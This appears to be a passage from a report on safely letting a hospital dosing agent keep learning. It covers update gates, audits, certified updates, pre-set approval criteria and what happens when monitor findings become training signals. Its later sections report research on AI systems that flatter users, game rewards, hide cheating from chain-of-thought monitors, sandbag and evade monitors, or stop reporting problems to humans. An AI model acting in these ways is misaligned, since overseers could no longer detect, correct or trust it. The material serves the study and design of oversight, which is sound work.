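Two protected cases are very few, however. If a rule damages one in ten of the tasks that used to work, the chance that two randomly chosen cases reveal it is

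1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

The gate would need 29 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a rule that harms one patient in ten, and about 3,000 for a rule that harms one in 1,000. Tayebati and colleagues therefore treat the 211 conflicts as the ones they happened to find, and they don't claim that the rules they kept were harmless.

When the gate could not rerun old cases, it checked only whether the original failure came back in the next three sessions, and did not check any protected cases. All four runs on command-line tasks relied on this weaker test, and the gate rejected no rules in any of them. A hospital should therefore treat an update it can't test properly as having failed the test.

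The gate also lets a new rule influence the agent during testing. That may be acceptable for office software, but a dosing agent with the same gate could give patients doses under an untested rule, so the hospital would have to run the trial silently.

In all 16 comparisons, agents with the gate completed more of their tasks than agents that wrote no rules, but the gains were mostly small. Only two of the confidence intervals excluded zero. In the largest comparison, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

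In one run, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna got worse even though every one of its rules had passed the first check. It began 0.017 ahead of the agent without rules, but by the last quarter of the run it was 0.016 behind, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second check, which reran stored cases with all the rules together, was meant to catch this kind of decline. It missed this one because it looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, and the loss was small and spread over many tasks. This resembles bio-creep, and a hospital would need to limit the total number of rules or the total change since the first version.

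The design also assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. Tayebati and colleagues offer no defence against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes elsewhere. Even with a well-behaved agent, the evaluator must be reliable, and an early version of theirs wrongly marked agents down for reading their own notices. The checks also raised total spending by 72 per cent and made tasks take between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

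### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran several tests on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still had to withdraw it. As the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

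The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares how some users respond to the new version with how others respond to the old one. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

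The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. If people gave a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they were likely to enjoy it in the test too. A dosing system that learned from pharmacists' approval would have the same problem if the hospital judged each update by how often pharmacists accepted its doses. The gate needs at least one measure the system did not train on, such as blood levels or an independent review of patients' charts.

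OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Like the agent with 70 rules, the model seems to have gone wrong because of a combination of changes that had each passed.

OpenAI says it finished the release on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours, although OpenAI had already changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. At the imaginary hospital, a 24-hour rollback would allow up to 20,000 more recommendations from a version that staff already knew was faulty.

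OpenAI later promised to block a release over concerns like those the testers raised, even if the A/B results looked good. The hospital could adopt a simple version of this rule: if a pharmacist who tries an update objects in writing, the hospital holds the update until someone outside the vendor has investigated.

### Random audits of updates that passed

A gate can also stop working over time. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), by a researcher at Spotify, examines when a company can release a change based on its test score alone, without an experiment on real users. The main example is a customer-support agent. The test score is the share of replies that an automated judge marks correct, and the outcome that matters is whether customers' problems stay solved for a week.

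Schultzberg argues that a judge's agreement with human experts is not enough to justify releasing a change on its test score alone. The company also needs to know whether past changes that raised the score improved the real outcome, and by how much. It can then set one threshold for releasing changes and another for dropping them. In his example, the company releases any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points, because the chance that such a change fails to improve the real outcome is at most 10 per cent. It drops changes that lower the score by 3.02 points or more and runs an experiment on everything in between. About 14 per cent of changes go straight to release, and about 80 per cent still need an experiment.

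The method can correctly block every release. Schultzberg applied it to 183 past experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy, predicting clicks from a language model's rating of how informative each headline was. The ratings barely predicted clicks, so the method set a release threshold of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement was 100. Every headline would therefore have needed an experiment.

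The judge can also mislead the gate if it is less accurate for one version than for the other. Suppose an update raises the share of correct answers from 63 to 65 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of correct answers and 95 per cent of wrong ones. An equally accurate judge would report a gain of 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points. If the judge recognises only 87 per cent of the new version's correct answers, perhaps because of their style, the reported gain falls by 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points. The result is

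1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

A real improvement now looks like a small decline. Testing more cases would only make the wrong result more precise.

Once such a gate is running, the company releases changes based on their score and no longer measures their real outcomes. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are then compatible with any rate of harm among those releases, from none to all. He proposes a random audit, in which the company runs experiments on a random sample of the changes that passed.

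He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, changes that raised the test score a lot helped customers less and less, as happens when developers or models learn to satisfy the test without doing better work. The company kept releasing about 19 changes a period based on their test scores, and 31 per cent of them were harmful or useless, although the gate was supposed to limit that share to 10 per cent.

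| | Share of simulated runs that detected the break |
|---|---|
| Monitoring only the changes that went to an experiment anyway | 1.7% |
| Also auditing a random 40 per cent of the changes that passed | 96% |

The first monitor was practically useless. It raised a false alarm in 4.7 per cent of runs before anything was wrong, more often than it found the real problem. With audits, the company typically noticed the problem three and a half periods after the break, and harmful or useless releases during the broken periods fell from 59 to 23 per run. These figures come from one simulated failure in a simplified model, so the rates would be different in practice. But audits helped for a general reason, which is that the problem was mostly among the changes that nobody was measuring.

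After an update passes its checks, the hospital could audit it by keeping the old version on a random half of the wards for a month, then comparing kidney injuries and drug levels between the two groups of wards. Like any experiment on patients, the audit would need consent and independent supervision.

A hospital would also have far fewer updates to learn from. Schultzberg's company typically needed about 27 audits to notice the break (19 × 0.4 × 3.5). If the evidence built up at the same rate, a hospital with monthly updates would need more than two years, even if it audited all of them. Auditing a sample makes sense for a company that releases hundreds of changes, but a hospital that makes four or 12 a year should follow up every one.

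An audit helps only if it measures the right outcome. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on real users before releasing it, and the users liked the new version.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Another approach is to prove in advance that no update can do too much damage. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights in which every set of weights meets a chosen requirement, such as at least 90 per cent accuracy on the original task. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the method moves them back to its edge. The guarantee holds for any update data, even data chosen to cause harm.

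In its simplest form, the region gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Take a tiny model with two weights that calculates a risk score for a patient as

score = 3 × w₁ + 2 × w₂

and warns the pharmacist if the score is above 7. If w₁ must stay between 1.9 and 2.1 and w₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, the score can only lie between 7.5 and 8.5. The pharmacist gets the warning whatever an update does within those limits. If an update tries to set w₁ to 2.4, the method sets it to 2.1. For a real network, the computer carries these ranges through every layer and checks the result on many cases.

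The ranges in In-Cell Learning, the method that leaves a model's compressed file unchanged, look similar but guarantee less, because they depend on how the file rounds each weight and do not limit how the model's behaviour may change.

The guarantee also has to allow for the limited number of test cases. If the hospital wants to be confident that the error rate is at most δ, with a chance β of being wrong, the worst error rate in the region on N held-out cases has to satisfy

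error rate ≤ δ − √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

With 10,000 cases and β at 5 per cent, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent, the hospital would need a test error rate of no more than 3.8 per cent, or no more than 1.1 per cent if it tested only 1,000 cases.

This calculation requires a measure with fixed limits, such as accuracy, and test cases that are a random sample of the patients the guarantee covers. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover new kinds of patient. If the hospital opened a ward for frail patients over 80, an update could keep its guaranteed accuracy for the old patient mix and still be dangerous on the new ward. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an update will be useful. If the correct response to a new disease lies outside the region, the method will prevent it.

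An average can also hide rare disasters. At 20,000 recommendations a day, an error rate of 5 per cent allows 1,000 wrong doses a day. In the proof, a slightly low dose and a fatal one count as equally wrong unless the hospital chooses a measure that distinguishes them by severity.

The method works best on small networks. The calculated ranges grow wider than the real ones with each layer, so a deep network may get a useful guarantee only if its early layers hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier and, for larger models, trained and certified only a final layer on top of frozen ones. In those settings, it matched or beat most standard methods for preventing a model from forgetting old tasks. It could suit the hospital's kidney warning if that is a small network, but it is not yet suitable for a whole language-model agent.

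### Criteria fixed before anyone sees the data

Somebody has to decide whether the system may start to learn. By then the vendor will have spent months building it, and the hospital may be looking forward to the benefits, so people will be tempted to read mixed results as good ones. Medical researchers reduce this temptation by publishing their criteria before they see their data.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes setting conditions in advance for trusting a monitor with more power, the same question that switching on learning raises. The monitor looks for cases where an AI system has turned an internal error into a plausible but false report. It first ran in shadow mode, where its findings triggered no alarms. Before reading the results, Wu wrote down what would justify letting it alert people. Before the live period began, Wu also set the rules for analysing that period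 and promised to publish bad results.

The monitor raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so the rules required Wu to report its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, as undefined. This was right, because the lack of alarms didn't show that the monitor was working. In earlier tests it had caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. At one stage of development, its live mode had also been switched on without having any effect, and a monitor in that condition would have raised no alarms either.

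Wu tested each of the monitor's detection rules by disabling it and checking that an old failure then went unnoticed. A hospital could test its update gate similarly, by secretly submitting updates designed to be harmful. If the gate rejects all 60 of them, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate for updates of that kind below about 5 per cent.

For the dosing system, the criteria might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

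| Question | Condition for switching learning on |
|---|---|
| Does the gate work? | It rejects all 60 deliberately harmful updates |
| Do its scores predict outcomes? | In at least eight silent trials of candidate updates, the gate's ranking of the versions agrees with an independent review of patients' charts |
| Are the outcomes complete? | At least 95 per cent of patients have a kidney test within three days of a dose |
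| Do people read the reports? | For three months, reviewers read every report within 24 hours |
| Does rollback work? | Night staff restore the old version within 15 minutes in two unannounced drills |
| What if a result is missing or unclear? | The system stays frozen |

The last row matters most. Without it, the hospital could treat a quiet month or an unfinished test as permission to go ahead.

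Someone independent also needs to set the criteria and decide whether they have been met. Wu built the monitor, wrote the criteria and judged the results, with help from an AI model that also drafted the paper. Wu describes this arrangement as a hazard. Fixed rules made it harder to explain away a disappointing result, but nobody else could check whether the rules were demanding enough. At the hospital, the vendor can supply evidence and answer questions, but the pharmacists' committee should set the criteria and make the decision. A statistician who works for neither the vendor nor the department that hopes to save money could analyse the results.

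A longer trial won't make up for weak criteria. Lyft tested its matching system for more than a year, but the published comparison could not show how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from planning ahead. The hospital should decide beforehand to compare the learning system with a frozen copy.

### A rollback that works and a public record

A hospital has to practise rolling back the system before it needs to do so. If the agent's instructions and memory have changed, they have to be restored along with the weights. Patients may also be halfway through a course of treatment produced by the faulty version, so staff need a list of everyone whose current dose came from that version. A pharmacist can then check those doses first.

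The old version also goes out of date while it is not in use. At the error rates in the earlier example, version 4.2 would lose its advantage over pharmacists working alone once its training data were ten months old. After that, the hospital should return to manual dosing or switch to a more recent version that has passed a full review.

The hospital should also publish what it changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format for this. A Reward Report describes what a system is trying to maximise and why its designers chose that goal, who has influence over it, how they built and tested it, and how they will maintain it. Its authors add an entry each time they change the system or discover that one of their assumptions was wrong, whereas most documents about AI models describe a finished product.

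For example, an entry for the dosing system could record that on 1 June the committee raised the penalty for kidney damage from 10 to 30, because the old reward favoured a policy that injured more patients. It would also record what the committee expected to happen to infection rates and when it would check them. If infections then rose, an outside researcher could connect the rise with the change in the reward, which would not be possible from a list of version numbers and test scores.

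Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and a film recommendation service. The samples show that the format can describe very different systems, but not that a company would report honestly and keep its report up to date. A vendor might leave out an embarrassing change or describe it vaguely. The hospital can make this harder by having the gate automatically write an entry for every update, including those it rejects, and by refusing to install any version without an entry.

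## What happens when reports become a training signal

Suppose the hospital has met its conditions and now lets the vendor train on the monitor's findings. While the policy was frozen, if the number of flagged doses fell, the patients, the staff or the monitor had changed. Once training penalises flagged doses, the number can also fall because the policy has started making errors that the monitor misses.

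### Two ways to lower the count

In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning as a loop, in which each update changes the outputs that the next round of training will score. With the monitor's flags as a penalty, and leaving false alarms aside, the loop could run like this:

1. The dosing system recommends 20 harmful doses a day, and the monitor flags 18 of them.
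2. Training lowers the reward for each flagged dose.
3. The policy shifts towards doses that attract fewer flags.
4. The monitor now flags nine harmful doses a day, so the reward rises.

If b is the number of harmful doses and s is the share that the monitor catches, the number of flags is

F = b × s

Harmful doses may have fallen to 10 a day with the monitor still catching 90 per cent, or there may still be 20 a day with the monitor catching only 45 per cent. F is 9 in both cases, so the penalty is the same and does not steer training towards the safer policy.

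This can happen without deceit. Suppose the monitor is good at spotting overdoses, which show up in kidney tests, but misses most doses that are too low to clear an infection. Penalising the system for flagged doses pushes all its doses down. Each reduction removes some overdose flags, and the infections left undertreated add few new ones.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case of a system doing the right thing for the wrong reason. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, and it scored perfectly until someone moved the coin.

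The effects may also spread to other behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit their rewards in coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, including by attempting sabotage.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text may contain information that the answer does not. Developers reward answers that show no intent to misbehave, so answers will seldom reveal it. If nobody scores the reasoning directly, that intent may still appear there, where a monitor can flag it. The paper adds that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

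This advantage depends on keeping the reasoning out of the reward. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating on its tasks, but the monitor found fewer signs of it. OpenAI's training guidelines address this danger by keeping the reasoning from automated graders.

OpenAI defines "monitorability" as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as deception. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring, because a model without that control will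 have difficulty keeping anything out of its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra weakened both findings six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests like these, but the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

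OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, some of that fall could reflect a lower s rather than a lower b. For a lower s to explain all of it, the monitor would have to catch misbehaviour only half as often in Astra as in Sol, which would be a very large drop. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so it probably does behave better, though the number of flags alone can't show by how much.

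Nobody has shown that training against a monitor caused Astra's lower monitorability. Astra also has a new design, the looped Transformer, which runs calculations through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing out its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that this design alarmed several safety experts, who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

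### Training on the reasoning by accident

A rule against scoring the reasoning is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number during the training of Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing it.

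OpenAI found similar mistakes in its past training after building a system to look for them. It concluded that they probably did little damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts at a task. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

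The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the mistake had raised. The rest comes from the size of the training run. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those. The share of all trajectories affected would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) An effect this small would not show up in the average scores. But frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one could exceed the training in almost all published experiments on the subject. The model might stop mentioning the goal and still have it. The reviewer considered suppression of this kind plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3 per cent.

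OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately scored the reasoning. All but one put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, without changing the features of the reasoning that OpenAI examined. Redwood found this evidence convincing for those features, but warned that rare remarks about a model's goals might disappear sooner.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. Redwood points out that training on final answers can also change the reasoning, and that a new model can pick up habits from an older model's outputs. The hospital should still use access rights to keep the vendor's training computers from opening the monitor's files, so that a mistake in the training code can't expose them.

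### Agents that stopped reporting

Reports can also become rarer even when nobody penalises them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation. A chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialist agents, which ran on the same model and shared a message board. They trained every agent on the same reward, which depended on the group's results.

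The researchers saved ten versions of the model between steps 50 and 200 of training and ran each one 30 times in three invented scenarios. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee or raise concerns with an independent inspector. In the second, a company asked its engineers to sign a doctored safety report, and they could tell the regulator. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would help solve a test, and they could alert the people running the test.

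| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans at step 50 | Lowest level | Reports at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | 100% of runs | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% from step 186 | 0% |

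The agents still recognised the problems. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered in their reasoning whether to alert the humans in at least 97 per cent of runs up to step 180, although almost none had sent an alert since step 150. Someone who counted only the reports might have concluded that the attacks had stopped. By step 200, the agents considered an alert in only 70 per cent of runs.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting faded because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. The decline was not universal, since reports about the doctored document returned to 68 per cent at step 190, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 could have been due to chance. The samples are also small. By the 3/n rule, no reports in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. In the last three versions of the cyberattack test, a different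 version of the model played the agents applying the pressure, although reporting had already collapsed by then.

The study is a good reason not to rely on a learning agent to report its own incidents. If the dosing agent learned only from blood levels, it might stop reporting its uncertainty to pharmacists. The hospital should have separate software create an incident record whenever a laboratory result crosses a set limit, even if the agent reports nothing.

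### Rewarding honest reports

Zarov and colleagues plan to experiment with rewarding agents for reporting to people outside their group. The way the reward is calculated would matter a great deal. Suppose the dosing agent loses 10 points for every error it admits. If it hides an error, the hospital discovers it with probability q and deducts P points. Hiding the error costs less on average when

q × P < 10

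If the hospital finds 20 per cent of hidden errors and deducts 30 points for each one it finds, the system loses an average of 6 points for hiding an error. It loses 10 for reporting one, so training would favour hiding errors. To prevent this, the hospital would have to raise the penalty for hidden errors above 50 points or find more of them.

The hospital could instead score the report separately from the dose. The dose would get the same score whatever the agent admitted, so the agent would lose no points by admitting an error. The report would gain a point if a check confirmed it and lose a point if a check contradicted it. Honest reports would then score better on average than dishonest ones, even if the hospital checked only a few. OpenAI has worked on this separation under the name "confessions".

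Separate scores still depend on the checks. If reviewers can't detect a certain kind of error, they will mark a report of "no errors" as accurate, and training will reward the agent for it. Separate scoring would also fail if the vendor used the admitted errors to penalise the dosing policy, because an agent that admitted less would again score better. OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra that more capable models do not automatically become more honest about their actions.

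### The case for training on known failures

Keeping reports out of training also has a drawback, because if the dosing system harms patients and that harm never influences a later version, the system will probably keep harming them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide good evidence that training on measured failures can produce real improvements. They asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, made-up claims and giving in to users' false beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, training the model for about half an hour, and sending it to a separate evaluator for scoring.

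For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The evaluator then took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, which is the nth root of the product of n results. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 33 per cent but its geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

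The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test entirely hidden from them. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to larger models and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

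Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods. Of those, 26 were repeat submissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 ended up among the methods the researchers reported. They acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that try harder.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model's Petri score was 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent. This is weaker evidence because Petri was both the agent's target and the researchers' measure of success.

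The approach works only for failures someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and they list unknown or rare failures as an open problem. Their results support letting the vendor train on a well-understood error, such as excessive doses for patients with poor kidney function, if the hospital checks the result with a test the vendor hasn't used.

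### How much pressure each use applies

A hospital can use its monitor's findings without making them a reward. The ways of using them differ in how much information about the monitor reaches the policy, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Use of the findings | Example | Information that reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No use in development | Reviewers read the reports and can switch the system off | None |
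| Human diagnosis and a targeted fix | Staff trace the vancomycin injury to a late data feed and repair it | Depends on the fix |
| Choosing among versions | The vendor keeps whichever of 16 candidates has the fewest flags | At most 4 bits per choice |
| Direct optimisation | Every flag lowers the reward | At most about 2,900 bits a day |

Choosing one of 16 candidates takes at most four yes-or-no answers, or four bits. This limits how much harm the choice can do. If one candidate in 1,000 happens to fool the monitor, the chance that a group of 16 contains such a candidate is at most 1.6 per cent, so the chance of choosing one is no higher than that. Chen and colleagues typically chose the best of about 150 methods, which takes about 7.2 bits and would raise the limit to 15 per cent. They warn that picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

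Under direct optimisation, the monitor gives a verdict on every dose. If it flags a share p of them, each verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. In the earlier example the monitor flagged 418 of 20,000 doses a day, so p is about 0.021 and H(p) about 0.147, which comes to roughly 2,900 bits a day. Direct optimisation can also do something that choosing cannot. It moves the policy a little at a time towards whatever reduces the flags, so it can produce a way of escaping the monitor that none of the original candidates had.

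These figures are upper limits on information and don't measure harm. Four bits are enough to select the most dangerous of 16 candidates if that one fools the monitor.

A targeted fix can carry much more information than a choice among versions, since a person may write thousands of new training examples. It is safer mainly because someone has first investigated why the error happened. Repairing the late data feed, for example, corrects the dose whether or not the monitor would have flagged the error. OpenAI staff similarly studied the failures of their model for long tasks before they changed it and restored access. But if the first fix fails and staff try 15 others, keeping the one with the fewest flags, they are again choosing among versions.

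Direct optimisation is easiest to justify when the findings, such as a measured drug level, are close to the outcome that matters. Optimising on the findings of a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is the hardest to justify, because the reasoning can change completely while the model's actions stay the same.

### Pressure from a read-only deployment

A read-only deployment still puts some pressure on later versions if developers read its reports. Suppose the vendor freezes each version for three months, reads the incident records, and chooses the next version from 16 candidates partly by how few flags they attract. Each choice provides up to four bits of selection, or up to 32 bits over two years. If each new group of candidates is derived from the last winner, the effects can build up, although far more slowly than under direct optimisation.

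An alarm that only stops training can have a similar effect. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But if a developer always stops the runs that set off the alarm and continues the others, the remaining models will include ones whose misbehavior the alarm misses, as well as ones that behave well.

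Rules about monitorability could create the same pressure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability. For the first level, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. The requirement is sensible, but companies would then keep the versions that do well on the monitorability tests, so regulators would need some tests that the companies had never used.

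### Monitors kept out of training

The hospital can protect itself by keeping at least one monitor out of both training and the choice between versions of the system. The pharmacists' committee would run it, and the vendor would not find out which doses it flagged.

A second monitor can show which of the two ways of lowering the count has occurred. Suppose reviewers confirm every flag. In a month, the training monitor finds A harmful doses, the held-out monitor finds B, and C of them appear on both lists. If each monitor is equally likely to catch a dose whether or not the other does, the total number of harmful doses is about

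N = A × B / C

| | Training monitor (A) | Held-out monitor (B) | Both (C) | Estimated total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the flags | 540 | 420 | 378 | 600 |
| After, if the doses are safer | 270 | 210 | 189 | 300 |
| After, if the policy escapes the training monitor | 270 | 420 | 189 | 600 |

The training monitor gives the same result in the last two rows, but the held-out monitor distinguishes them. In the last row, the training monitor has found only 45 per cent of the doses on the held-out list, down from 90 per cent. The estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same errors, so the held-out monitor should use different evidence. For example, if the training monitor reads the agent's reasoning, the held-out monitor could use blood tests. Random audits of approved updates would be a further check.

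When a held-out monitor finds a danger that nothing else has found, the hospital can't let patients come to harm in order to keep the monitor independent. It should block the dose, look for the cause and tell the vendor what to repair, without handing over the full list of flagged cases. But once the vendor has used a finding to change the system, the monitor is no longer completely independent of it.

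Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They used their hidden test to decide which leading method to examine further, so they no longer treated it as the final test for that purpose. Instead, they relied on Petri, which they had not used to make that choice. A hospital could likewise keep several monitors in reserve, record each time a finding from one of them influences development, and replace any monitor it has used too often.

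Outsiders could check that record. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that independent reviewers examine intermediate versions of a model, its reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs, because testing only the finished model may not reveal scheming. At the hospital, such reviewers could check whether the vendor ever trained on the held-out findings or used them to choose a version.
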